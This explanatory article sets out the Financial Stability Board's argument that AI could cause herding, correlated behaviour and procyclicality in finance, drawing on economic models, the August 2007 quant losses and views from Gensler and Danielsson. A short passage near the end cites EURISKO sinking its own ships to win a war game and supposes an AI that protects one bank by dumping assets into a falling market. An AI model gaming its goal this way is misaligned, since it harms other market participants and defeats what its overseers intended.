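# The Financial Stability Board's argument that AI could cause herding and correlated behaviour in financial markets

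## What the Financial Stability Board is, and what herding, correlation and procyclicality mean

Banks, insurers and investment funds use artificial intelligence (AI) to score borrowers, price insurance, choose investments and trade. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has warned that many of these firms could rely on the same AI models and data, act alike as a result, and make a market shock worse. It raised the concern in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017) and returned to it in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The argument draws on three ideas from financial economics: herding, correlated behaviour and procyclicality. These often occur together, but each can occur alone.

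### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB took its present form in 2009, when the leaders of the G20 group of large economies gave a broader mandate to its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum. Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), it coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, and it assesses "vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses that can turn a shock into a disruption of the financial system. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, 25 jurisdictions send 59 representatives to its decision-making Plenary, alongside bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The Plenary decides by consensus. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs it, and a secretariat of 40 people in Basel supports its work. The FSB has no treaty basis, and its reports are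 not binding. Members commit to carry out agreed policies at home, and the FSB points out that they have the authority to do so because they include the main officials who set financial stability policy in their countries.

### Herding

Economists usually define herding more narrowly than in ordinary speech, where a herd is any crowd of investors moving the same way. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, a survey by Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) published by the IMF, counts an investor as herding if learning what others have done reverses the decision the investor would otherwise have made. Herding in this sense means copying others. A firm may copy another firm's trade or, as the FSB used the word in 2024, its choice of model or data source. For definitions, the FSB referred readers to two economics papers from the early 1990s, which give different reasons why a sensible person would copy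 others.

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) showed that rational people can herd. In its opening example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows there is a 51 per cent chance that A is the better one. Each person also has a private hint, which may be wrong but is as reliable as anyone else's. People arrive one at a time and can see where earlier arrivals went, but not their hints. Suppose that 99 of the hints favour B, and that the one person whose hint favours A arrives first.

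1. The first person has a hint for A and goes to A.
2. The second person has a hint for B but can infer that the first had a hint for A. The two hints cancel out. That leaves the original odds, which favour A, so the second person goes to A.
3. The third person also has a hint for B, and can work out that the second would have gone to A with either hint. The second choice therefore carries no information. The third person is in exactly the position the second was in, and goes to A.
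4. Everyone else reasons the same way.

All 100 end up at A, although the hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own hint, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls this harm to later arrivals the "herd externality".

The loss of information can be large. Bikhchandani and Sharma work through a similar model in which each private signal is right 55 per cent of the time. The crowd settles on the wrong choice 43.4 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a person acting alone, so watching one another helps its members very little. Herds of this kind also break easily, because people who know that a crowd formed on weak evidence will abandon it when a little new public information arrives.

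In the second paper, *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein traced copying to managers' concern for their reputations. Suppose that two investment managers decide one after the other, and that neither they nor their employers know whether they are any good. Able managers tend to receive the same information, while poor ones receive noise. If the second manager goes against the first and turns out to be wrong, the employer will suspect incompetence. If both make the same mistake, the employer is more likely to blame bad luck, because the same information could have misled two able managers. It is therefore rational for the second manager to copy the first, even when their own information points the other way, although such copying is wasteful for society.

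Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that reputational herding does not generally require able managers to make partly the same errors, although Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. The requirement came from a special assumption that a manager's signal reveals nothing about the manager's own ability. In the simplest symmetric version of the model, that assumption holds only if the investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. If the odds are uneven, the second manager may copy the first even if their signals are independent, so reputation can cause herding under more general conditions than Scharfstein and Stein claimed.

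Both models are hard to apply to a stock market, because buying a share raises its price, whereas a restaurant does not become more expensive as people walk in. Bikhchandani and Sharma, drawing on work by Avery and Zemsky, show how this can prevent herding. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and each investor receives a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. When the first investor buys, the price rises from 0 to 0.40, because other traders infer that the investor had a good signal. A second investor with a bad signal now values the share at 0 and will not pay 0.40. With a good signal, the same investor values it at about 0.69 and buys. Each investor follows their own signal, so no herd forms. Herding can still occur if traders do not know how well informed the others are, since they may mistake a series of imitators for well-informed investors. Even so, Bikhchandani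 and Sharma see little scope for deliberate copying in individual shares, because investors rarely learn of one another's holdings soon enough.

These objections apply less to the copying of models. A bank that picks a credit model because its rivals use it is more like the diner than the share trader, because no market price adjusts to reflect the information in its rivals' choices. Trading strategies are a partial exception. The FSB noted in 2017 that a machine-learning strategy may become less profitable as more traders adopt it, which would give others less reason to copy it.

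### Correlated behaviour without copying

Firms can also act alike without watching each other. Suppose ten banks use the same credit-scoring model. Unemployment rises in one region, the model lowers the score of every borrower there, and all ten banks cut their lending in the same week. Each bank would have done so whatever the other nine did, because they all put the same data into the same model.

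One way to tell herding from correlation is to ask what a firm would have done if it could not see its competitors. A firm that would have acted differently was herding, while one that would have acted the same way was correlated with its competitors but did not copy them. Both can occur in a single episode. The ten banks may have chosen their model by looking at one another, which is herding, and then cut their lending independently some years later. A regulator who looked only at the lending decisions would find no imitation.

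A shared model is one of many causes of correlated behaviour. Bikhchandani and Sharma give the example of a sudden rise in interest rates, which makes shares less attractive to almost everyone, so investors who have all read the same announcement sell together. They call this "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient.

Correlated selling can be a correct response to bad news. Suppose a large company admits to having hidden its debts, and every fund that holds its bonds sells within the hour. The trades are highly correlated, and some of the funds may run the same model, but the bonds are worth less than people thought and their price ought to fall. If half the funds had held on just to avoid selling together, the price would have stayed too high for longer and some buyers would have overpaid. A shared model is dangerous because it can lead many funds to make the same mistake. If the model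 misclassifies a harmless filing as a sign of distress, every fund that uses it sells in error, and the investors who would normally profit by buying from them may be making the same mistake.

These cases are hard to tell apart from trading data alone. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that it may even be impossible to distinguish intentional from spurious herding, because so many things can affect an investment decision. On its research blog, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) similarly criticised earlier empirical studies for interpreting clusters of trades as herd behaviour, when they might have been common reactions to public announcements. The fact that many funds sold on the same day therefore does not show that they copied one another, or that they were wrong to sell.

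### Procyclicality

A rule or practice is procyclical if it tends to push markets in the direction they are already moving. Herding and correlated behaviour involve at least two firms, but a single fund can follow a procyclical rule, such as a common type of risk limit.

Suppose a fund holds assets worth 100 and may risk a one-day loss of at most 5. It measures that risk as 2.33 times the daily volatility of its assets times their value. Volatility is the standard deviation of daily returns, a measure of how widely they vary. If returns follow a normal distribution, losses should exceed the fund's risk measure on about one day in a hundred. At a volatility of 2 per cent, the measure is 2.33 × 0.02 × 100 = 4.66, which is within the limit. If volatility doubles to 4 per cent, the measure doubles to 9.32, and the fund must reduce its holdings to 5 ÷ (2.33 × 0.04), or about 54. It has to sell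 nearly half its assets to comply with the limit, even though its managers' view of those assets has not changed.

| Daily volatility | Measured risk on assets of 100 | Largest holding the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 215 |
| 2% | 4.66 | 107 |
| 3% | 6.99 | 72 |
| 4% | 9.32 | 54 |
| 5% | 11.65 | 43 |

The rule also lets the fund more than double its holdings in a calm market with volatility of 1 per cent. The fund can therefore buy when markets are quiet, but must sell when they are turbulent.

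A single fund selling assets worth 46 will probably find buyers easily. If a hundred such funds have the same limit and the same estimate of volatility, they must sell 4,600 in total at the same moment. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that somebody has to buy what they sell, so the buyers must be investors who do not follow the same rule. If there are few such investors, they will buy only at much lower prices. The fall in prices causes losses for the funds and raises measured volatility, which tightens the limit again. If volatility rises to 5 per cent, each fund may hold only 43, so it must sell up to 11 more, and those sales can push prices down further. Economists call this endogenous risk, because market participants create it by reacting to one another. The process stops when enough outside buyers arrive or the funds have little left to sell.

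The harm in this example arises because all the funds apply the same limit at once, even though none copies another and each limit is prudent on its own. The FSB notes that AI models built to similar risk management standards can likewise produce uniform assessments of risk and so make markets more procyclical.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Something close to this happened well before modern AI, in the week of 6 August 2007, when a number of quantitative long/short equity hedge funds suffered unprecedented losses. These funds use statistical models to choose shares. They buy the shares the model ranks highly and "short" the ones it ranks poorly, meaning they borrow those shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. In a market-neutral fund, the two sides are meant to balance, so that a general rise or fall in the market has little effect.

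Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, inferred that the losses that month began when someone rapidly closed one or more large market-neutral portfolios. The speed of the selling and its effect on prices suggested a forced sale, by either a fund with several strategies or a bank's own trading desk. The seller may have faced a margin call, which is a lender's demand for more collateral, or may have decided to reduce risk. Closing such a portfolio means selling the favoured shares and buying back the shorted ones, which moves prices against both sides of any similar portfolio. A fund with a similar portfolio therefore loses money even if it has not traded, and may then have to cut its own holdings. Khandani and Lo concluded that the initial losses put pressure on a broader set of equity portfolios.

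In a follow-up paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) narrowed down the timing. Their simulations pointed to an unwinding on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and another on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1:00 p.m. They also inferred that market-makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew capital starting on 8 August, which would have removed some of the buyers whom forced sellers most needed. In their reconstruction, the wider unwinding of similar portfolios began in July and continued until the end of the year.

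The evidence for this account is indirect. Khandani and Lo used a database of hedge funds and simulated what a typical strategy would have earned, and they added transaction records in the follow-up. They offered the forced sale as a hypothesis. Their evidence that market-makers withdrew comes largely from a simulated market-making strategy, which they report lost heavily in the week of 6 August but made money before and after it. If their reconstruction is right, the losses required similar portfolios and a hurried seller, but the funds did not have to copy one another. Researchers at different funds who found the same patterns in the same share price records would have bought many of the same shares, and a margin call at one fund could then have hurt all the others.

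## The FSB's argument, premise by premise

In Khandani and Lo's account of August 2007, similar portfolios tied many hedge funds together. The FSB's concern is that AI could create such ties more widely, in lending and insurance as well as in trading. It scattered the argument over several passages of its 2017 report and gathered most of it into one section in 2024. The argument has four premises:

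1. Adoption: firms use AI for decisions that move markets or credit.
2. Convergence: those firms come to rely on the same or similar models and data.
3. Similarity: similar models and data lead firms to similar actions.
4. Amplification: similar actions taken together make market stress worse.

The argument depends on all four premises. If banks use AI only to summarise documents, for instance, their use of the same model hardly affects markets.

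### Adoption

The FSB had little data in 2017, so its drafting team relied on published research and on conversations with companies, including two workshops attended by seven financial institutions, six AI firms, three large technology companies and two industry organisations. The FSB concluded from these sources that parts of the financial system were actively using AI, and that its use in portfolio management and fraud detection appeared to be growing rapidly.

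By 2024 the FSB saw AI use accelerate notably, but most of the uses it found were in internal operations and regulatory compliance, which matter little to this argument. Lenders, insurers and asset managers also used AI in credit decisions, claims and portfolio management, though the FSB could not tell how central AI was to these activities. National authorities had only irregular snapshots of AI use, covering narrow groups of firms. The FSB also expected large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on large amounts of text, to spread older kinds of AI by helping programmers write the code for credit and fraud models.

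The consultation version of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) reported that AI adoption appeared to have accelerated again. Systematic trading firms and large asset managers were early users of machine learning, while banks remained more cautious about using AI for core front-office financial decisions. The adoption premise is therefore better supported for systematic trading than for banking.

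### Convergence

In 2017 the FSB mainly had trading strategies in mind. If traders who used machine learning outperformed the rest, many others might adopt similar strategies. But the FSB said there was "no evidence of this occurring to date".

It also described how a strategy's returns can become correlated with other investors' returns as more of them adopt it. Investors value returns that do not rise and fall with everyone else's, so they are drawn to strategies that produce them. Suppose a fund discovers that it can predict a retailer's sales by counting cars in satellite images of its car parks. At first, few others hold the same shares for the same reason. If hundreds of funds adopt the method, they will hold the same retailers' shares, and one fund's forced sale will hurt all the others.

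In 2017 the FSB had little evidence of convergence, and some of what it cited weighed against it. The FSB warned that volatility might increase if many high-frequency traders, who buy and sell by computer within fractions of a second, used a similar AI strategy. The footnote to that warning quotes an earlier FSB report on robo-advisors (automated investment advice services), which found "no empirical evidence so far on convergence of robo-advisors' algorithms or portfolios". That finding concerns a different business from high-frequency trading and doesn't support the warning.

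In 2024 the FSB shifted its attention from strategies to the models and data behind them. The FSB listed four reasons why firms might end up with the same ones:

- Herding: firms imitate one another's choice of models and data.
- Network externalities: a model supplied by an outside company may improve as more people use it, which gives other firms a reason to choose it too.
- Limited choice: few models or data sources may perform well enough.
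- Lack of transparency: suppliers may not disclose their training data, so firms can rely on the same data without knowing it.

Herding here means copying models, whereas in 2017 the FSB used the word for traders adopting similar strategies. Undisclosed training data is a problem even for firms that try not to copy, because a firm that buys an unusual model to be different may unknowingly get one trained on much of the same data as its competitors' models.

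The FSB noted some of these pressures in 2017, writing that firms might favour the same suppliers for their reputation, scale and compatibility with other systems. Its main concern then was that a dominant supplier might fail. In 2024 it treated dependence on suppliers and correlation as separate vulnerabilities, although one can contribute to the other. An outage at a shared supplier stops many firms from acting, while a shared model may make them all act in the same way.

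The FSB saw LLMs as a new reason to expect convergence. Training one from scratch costs too much for most financial firms, so they generally use a model that a technology company has already trained, and may then adapt it with their own data. The adapted models still have a common core because most LLMs use the same basic design, the transformer, and the FSB believed that many had been trained partly on the same collections of web pages. It added that text written by LLMs could end up on the web and in the training data of later models, making them more alike.

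The FSB also pointed to freely downloadable models and specialised models for particular tasks, which work against convergence. As of April 2024, users had downloaded each of 98 text-generation models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a public repository. The FSB considered model training more competitive than the other two parts of the LLM supply chain it examined, cloud services and computer chips. Concentration in chips matters less to this premise, since firms can run quite different models on the same hardware. But the 98 models are less diverse than they seem if most of them were trained on the same text.

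### Similarity

The FSB largely assumed the similarity premise in 2017. It wrote that if a critical group of firms relied on the same data and algorithms, a shock to the data could under certain market conditions affect the group "as if it were a single node". This could happen even if the group consisted of hundreds or thousands of legally independent companies. A strategy devised to exploit a widely used algorithm could have the same effect.

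The 2024 version is broader. The FSB replaced "node" with "institution", dropped the condition about the state of the market, and referred to shocks in general. It also gave a reason: models trained on similar data are more likely to make correlated predictions. It explicitly extended the point to insurance pricing. For example, if several insurers use the same flood model and it underestimates the risk in one valley, they will all charge too little there and all take losses in the same flood.

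Some arithmetic shows why correlated errors matter. This illustration is not the FSB's. Suppose 100 firms each estimate the value of a bond, and each firm's error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. Let *r* be the correlation between any two firms' errors. The variance of the average error is then

*s*² × (1 + 99*r*) ÷ 100.

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the standard deviation of the average is 0.10*s*, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out. It rises to about 0.55*s* if *r* is 0.3. If *r* is 1, as in the FSB's single node, it rises to *s*, so the 100 firms together are no more accurate than one. The table shows the results when each firm's error has a standard deviation of 10 dollars.

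| Correlation between firms' errors | Typical error of the average, 100 firms | Typical error of the average, 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $0.32 |
| 0.1 | $3.30 | $3.18 |
| 0.3 | $5.54 | $5.48 |
| 0.5 | $7.11 | $7.07 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

A correlation of just 0.1 more than triples the typical error of 100 firms' average estimate. Once errors are correlated, adding firms hardly reduces this error, so a market with a thousand participants can still be fragile. However, the harm from a shared model depends on its accuracy as well as on how many firms use it, and it may be more accurate than the models it replaces. If 100 firms whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 all moved to one model that halved each firm's typical error to 5 dollars, the error of their average would fall slightly, from 5.54 to 5 dollars.

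The FSB observed in 2017 that firms were training many models in a period of low volatility, so the models might recommend the wrong actions in a crisis. Firms whose models all lack training on volatile periods would tend to make their largest errors together during a crisis, when those errors do the most harm.

Correlated predictions do not always lead to correlated actions. Two banks may receive the same forecast of loan losses, but one may have ample capital and keep lending while the other has to cut back. The FSB made a related concession that the effect of LLMs depends on how firms use them. Correlations could rise significantly if firms widely use LLMs to develop investment strategies, guide risk management and build new AI applications, but the effect is likely to be minimal if firms mainly use them to draft documents, train staff and retrieve information.

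AI might make firms less alike. In 2017 the FSB described a benign case in which many firms develop different trading applications, robo-advisors tailor portfolios to each customer, and hedge funds find new strategies unrelated to existing ones. In 2024 it repeated the point about customised strategies. The argument is plausible, but it requires customised portfolios to trade differently from one another. A thousand portfolios with different mixes of shares and bonds may still all sell shares when the model they share predicts a fall.

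### Amplification

In 2017 the FSB wrote that herding into similar machine-learning strategies had the potential to amplify financial shocks, as herding of any kind does. In 2024 it wrote more specifically that correlated uses of AI in trading can increase volatility, worsen shortages of buyers in a downturn, and make flash crashes more likely. A flash crash is a sudden collapse in prices, often followed by a quick recovery. The FSB also mentioned the procyclical effect of similar risk standards.

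Automation could speed this up. The FSB gave the example of companies that use partly automated services to manage their cash. If these services react immediately to bad news about a bank, and payment systems work around the clock, many companies could withdraw their deposits before the bank can respond, and the damage could spread without anyone selling shares or bonds.

A further danger comes from the "kill switches" that let people turn off automated systems. The FSB warned in 2017 that users who did not understand what their AI tools were doing might all switch them off at once, and might turn them back on only when others did. It repeated the warning about simultaneous shutdowns in 2024. This danger does not depend on the convergence premise, because firms with entirely different models could all become nervous and stop trading at the same time, much as market-makers seem to have withdrawn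 in August 2007.

In 2017 the FSB noted that firms might use AI to operate with less cash in reserve and more borrowed money while staying within the rules. A firm with little cash in reserve has to sell after a smaller loss, so a smaller initial shock can start a chain of forced sales.

On the other hand, the FSB argued that AI could process information faster and correct pricing errors before they grew large. It also suggested in both reports that AI might bring new investors into the market. New investors help if they are willing to buy when others are selling, but they make herding worse if they follow the same automated advice as everyone else.

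In 2024 the FSB proposed transparency requirements, circuit breakers and better monitoring as remedies. Circuit breakers are rules that pause trading on an exchange after a large price move, giving people time to check whether a fall makes sense. They address amplification but leave firms just as dependent on the same models. They also do nothing for lending, because an exchange cannot stop banks from all turning down the same borrowers. For lending and insurance, much therefore depends on the authorities noticing in advance that firms rely on similar models.

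### What the FSB cited in 2024

The FSB's footnotes show how much it relied on theory. The source it cited most often on correlation is a 2020 working paper by Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey. It also drew on a 2023 IMF note about generative AI, a 2021 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and a 2022 journal article by the economist Jon Danielsson and co-authors. For depositor behaviour, it cited its own study of the March 2023 banking turmoil.

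| Claim in the 2024 report | What the FSB cites |
|---|---|
| Models trained on similar data tend to make correlated predictions | Gensler and Bailey |
| Correlated AI trading can worsen volatility and liquidity crunches | Gensler and Bailey; the IMF note; the OECD report |
| A shock could hit firms with shared models and data like a single institution | The FSB report of 2017 |
| Similar risk standards can make markets more procyclical | The IMF note; Danielsson and co-authors |
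| Many LLMs learned from the same web pages | No source; the FSB calls this "widely believed" |
| Automated depositors could threaten banks' funding | The FSB's study of March 2023 |

The FSB presented no measurements of correlation among firms that use AI. The study of March 2023 covers a real episode of stress, but it is about depositors and interest rates, not shared models. The claim about a single institution restates the FSB's own reasoning from seven years earlier, so the two reports should not count as separate evidence for it. None of this shows that the argument is wrong. Authorities could not have proof of a new kind of crisis until one happened, and the FSB did call for better data.

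### The attempt to measure correlation

The FSB took up the problem of data at the request of South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025. For *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), it surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. A large majority collected data on the adoption of AI, but fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. Only a few collected any data on correlations. Some of those only asked firms to rank herding and common models against other risks, which shows what firms worry about but not how similar the firms are.

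The FSB acknowledged that no direct indicators of AI-driven correlation were available. Supervisors had no measure of how AI models interact and no results from stress tests of them. The FSB proposed three kinds of indirect indicator instead.

The simplest measure is a count of the firms that use each popular pre-trained model or training dataset, together with features such as the model's objective and time horizon. This would test the convergence premise directly, but it would not show whether the firms act alike.

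Authorities could also look for a statistical link between the use of AI in a particular activity and the volatility or correlation of prices in that market. As an early example, the FSB cited a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading. The FSB warned that causes would be hard to establish. Prices also move together when investors respond to the same news, and firms may adopt AI fastest in markets that were already volatile.

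The last proposal is to find out how much autonomy AI models have in key markets. Firms with identical models may still act differently if a person reviews each recommendation, but similar outputs lead to similar actions more reliably if the models trade or approve loans on their own.

The FSB also conceded in 2025 that there was still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affected market outcomes. Its 2017 admission was about a different question, whether traders were imitating successful machine-learning strategies. In 2025 the FSB still lacked good evidence for the later steps of its argument, and most of its members were not collecting the data that might provide it.

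### The sound practices of 2026

The FSB next advised firms, proposing 12 voluntary practices in a consultation report in June 2026 and publishing the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a news article on the final version, lists four practices on organisation-wide governance and eight on managing AI from selection to use. They cover areas such as data quality, testing, human oversight and cyber security. According to DIGIT, the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers after the consultation.

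All 12 practices concern the conduct of individual firms, and none is about correlation between firms. The closest is the practice on outside suppliers, under which firms should consider concentration in the supply chain.

In the consultation report, the FSB reasoned that responsible adoption by firms reduces the risks to financial stability. This is convincing for risks such as a badly tested model or a careless supplier, but less so for correlation. A hundred banks could each compare the available credit models, test them thoroughly, and choose the same one because it is the best. Each bank would have acted responsibly, but a single error in the model could still affect them all. A bank can examine its own dependence on a supplier, but it usually won't know how many competitors use the same model or how they would respond to its output. A supervisor could count the users of each model,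 as the FSB suggested in 2025.

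## The warnings of Gary Gensler and Jon Danielsson

The FSB's 2026 practices apply to individual firms, but correlation arises between firms. Gary Gensler made this point in 2020, before he became chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and he repeated it in office. He mainly feared that firms would depend on the same few suppliers of models and data. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, expects firms to become alike even without a common supplier, because good AI systems tend to find the same answers.

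### Gensler and Bailey's five pathways

Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, asked what would happen if deep learning were widely used in finance. Deep learning is a type of AI that uses neural networks with many layers to find patterns in data. They described five ways it could make the financial system more fragile. Vereckey summarised these for MIT's business school in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*.

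The first is uniform data. Gensler and Bailey observed that users in many industries converge on a few important datasets, such as Google's road traffic data. Models trained on the same data would probably make "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep".

The second is uniform model design. Gensler and Bailey cite as a precedent the financial sector's reliance on three credit rating agencies before 2008 to assess securities backed by pools of debt. Even without AI, investors who trusted the same faulty ratings made the same mistake. Gensler and Bailey thought deep learning models could add to the danger because the way these models are built makes them more sensitive and makes extreme events more likely.

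The third is regulation designed for older technology. Lightly regulated start-ups may adopt deep learning faster than large banks, so some activities could move beyond regulators' oversight. Supervisors also expect firms to explain their models, which is hard to do with deep learning. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quotes Gensler and Bailey: "If deep learning predictions were explainable, they wouldn't be used in the first place."

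The two remaining pathways are coordination between algorithms at different firms, which regulators might detect only afterwards, and standardised chatbots that give many clients the same investment advice. Axios suggested requiring firms that use AI to hold more capital or to check the AI's results against simpler models. Extra capital would help firms absorb losses from a shared error. A simpler model might catch the error, unless every firm used the same one.

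Angelo Calvello, co-founder of an investment firm that uses deep learning, rejected the argument in a column for Institutional Investor, *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*. He argued that two managers solving the same problem with the same kind of network would still build different models, because each makes scores of choices about data, architecture and training. He saw traditional quantitative investing as the real monoculture, because its managers feed similar data into the same few decades-old methods.

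Calvello has a commercial interest in the question, but his objection is serious for firms that build their own models. In a Bank of England working paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) trained deep learning models on the same data with slightly different settings and found that their predictions were similar. Small design choices may therefore matter less than Calvello supposes, but the experiment does not address his point that managers also choose different data.

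### Gensler's warnings in office

Gensler (2023) applied the argument to newer AI models in *Isaac Newton to AI*, a speech he gave on 17 July 2023. He said that AI could promote herding because firms would be "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". A base model is a general model on which other companies build their own products. He thought that base models would improve with use, which could leave only a few suppliers. The herding he describes is correlated behaviour rather than copying.

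Gensler's statements soon became more confident. In the July speech, he said AI "may play a central role" in the official reports on a future crisis. By early August, Fortune (2023) had quoted him as saying that the technology "will be the center of future crises". That October, according to CFO Dive, he predicted that finance would probably end up with no more than four AI platforms. He gave the example of a pool of mortgage data so good that every lender would have to use it. After a crisis, he said, investigators might find that "everybody was relying on the same model". In early 2024, according to FedScoop, he told a webinar that the whole financial sector would indirectly rely on a few central nodes, and warned that "if those nodes have it wrong, the monoculture goes one way".

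Gensler returned to the subject on a podcast in May 2026, after leaving the SEC. In *On AI in Finance*, Gensler (2026) expected one or two LLMs to dominate in each of the United States and China, and a crisis with such a model at its core, perhaps in the 2030s. His main illustration was the film *Her*, in which a virtual assistant serving thousands of people suddenly goes offline, but an outage is a different danger from herding.

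In the same interview Gensler estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of the AI used in finance is still the machine learning and deep learning common between 2015 and 2020. If so, Calvello's objection still applies to much of the AI in use, since a firm can train such models itself. Gensler's argument about base models is mostly a forecast. The older models could still be alike if firms train them on the same data.

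Gensler's argument about regulation does not depend on which kind of AI firms use. In the 2023 speech, he said that the rules on model risk needed updating but would "not be sufficient" even then, because they mainly address risks at individual firms. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the Federal Reserve System, have since given this point a mathematical form. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they modelled groups of AI agents built on a common foundation model (or base model). In their analysis, separating the agents and making them more varied helps to contain contagion but cannot reduce system-wide risk below a certain level. Lowering that level requires preventing the initial failure or removing the common exposure.

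### The SEC proposal of 2023

On 26 July 2023, nine days after Gensler's speech, the SEC proposed rules on "predictive data analytics", a term that included AI. According to the law firm Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the aim was to stop brokers and investment advisers from using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm and harmed investors. A trading app that nudged customers to trade more often because it earned money on each trade would have been a typical target. The rules did not deal with herding, and would have done nothing to make advisers less alike if they had all used the same model in their clients' interests.

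Opponents mainly objected to the proposal's breadth. According to the legal summary *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, the definition of covered technology included any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process" used for the purposes listed in the rules. Read literally, that might include an ordinary spreadsheet formula. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reported that the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens".

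The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), it said that it did not intend to issue final rules and would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. The withdrawal is little evidence for or against Gensler's warning, because the SEC never proposed a rule based on it.

### Danielsson on endogenous risk and rare crises

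Danielsson begins with the distinction between exogenous and endogenous risk made in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2021), the journal article that the FSB cited in 2024. A fund that estimates tomorrow's losses from past prices treats risk as exogenous, like the weather, because it assumes that nobody's response to the risk changes it. This works well enough on ordinary days. Endogenous risk, as in the earlier example of funds with identical risk limits, is worst when market participants stop acting independently. That tends to happen when lenders demand more collateral or clients withdraw money, because many firms then have to sell for the same reason.

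AI is well suited to exogenous risk, where it can learn from many similar events, but crises offer far fewer examples. Danielsson and colleagues cite an IMF database in which a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. Training data covering 43 years in one country would include more than 10,000 trading days but only about one crisis. Data from other countries would help less than it might seem, because each crisis has different causes.

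The size of a loss is also a poor guide to its danger. On 19 October 1987 the US stock market fell by about 23 per cent, with almost no effect on the wider economy. Danielsson and colleagues calculate that losses on subprime mortgages, those made to risky borrowers, would have stayed below $300 billion in the 2008 crisis even if half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered only half the money. The prospect of such losses still crippled the financial system, because it exposed connections between firms that nobody had noticed. A model can't learn about such connections if its data don't record them.

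Recent research suggests that AI may cope with new crises better than this implies. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research describes a model that Antonio Coppola and Christopher Clayton trained on 14 years of data on investors' holdings, ending in 2019. It accurately predicted how investors traded in the crash of 2020. This is evidence against the strongest form of Danielsson's claim, but it is only one crash, and the training data would have included the crisis of 2008. Predicting trades is also easier than predicting how investors would respond to a new policy. Danielsson and colleagues stress that people change their behaviour when the rules change, and Coppola recommends combining AI with traditional economic models.

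It is also hard to decide what an AI should aim for in a crisis. "Keep the system safe" is too vague an instruction for a machine to follow, and officials usually learn what they needed to protect only once the crisis is under way. Danielsson and colleagues cite EURISKO, a 1980s AI program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. No one had thought to forbid this. An AI told to protect a bank's solvency might likewise sell everything it could into a falling market, which could save the bank but ruin others.

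### Why better risk models could make firms more alike

Two funds with poor risk models hold different portfolios partly because their models make different mistakes. As the models improve, each fund gets closer to the best portfolio for its goals. Most financial firms want to earn as much as possible within their risk limits, so Danielsson and colleagues expect their portfolios to become more alike, which they call a risk monoculture. A few widely used risk systems, such as BlackRock's Aladdin, already tend to have this effect, but in principle a monoculture could develop even if every firm built its own model.

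On this account, AI would manage everyday risks better than older methods, so losses would be smaller and rarer for years. Managers would come to trust it and take on more risk. When something happened that none of the models had anticipated, their estimates would be wrong in the same way. The models would then revise those estimates in the same direction and recommend that firms sell the same assets at the same time.

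The weakest step in the argument is the inference that similar estimates of risk lead to similar trades, since firms with the same forecast may still act differently. Danielsson and colleagues accept that differences in goals and perceptions help stabilise markets, but they expect AI to make firms behave more alike even when their appetites for risk differ. They cite the quantitative funds of August 2007, but this is only a loose example, since Khandani and Lo's explanation of the episode does not depend on a faulty risk model.

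### Running or staying

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, reduced a firm's decision under stress to a choice between running and staying. For a lender, running means withdrawing its money. The best choice depends on what others do, because a lender that stays while the rest run may lose heavily. AI systems would have precise information, much of it from the same data, and would act on it quickly, so they could settle on running or staying much faster than people do.

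Suppose, as an illustration not taken from their paper, that ten lenders have each lent 100 to the same fund. A lender that runs gets back 98 for certain. A lender that stays gets 105 if most of the others stay, but only 60 if most of them run. Staying has the higher expected return only if the lender puts the chance that most of the others will stay above about 84 per cent.

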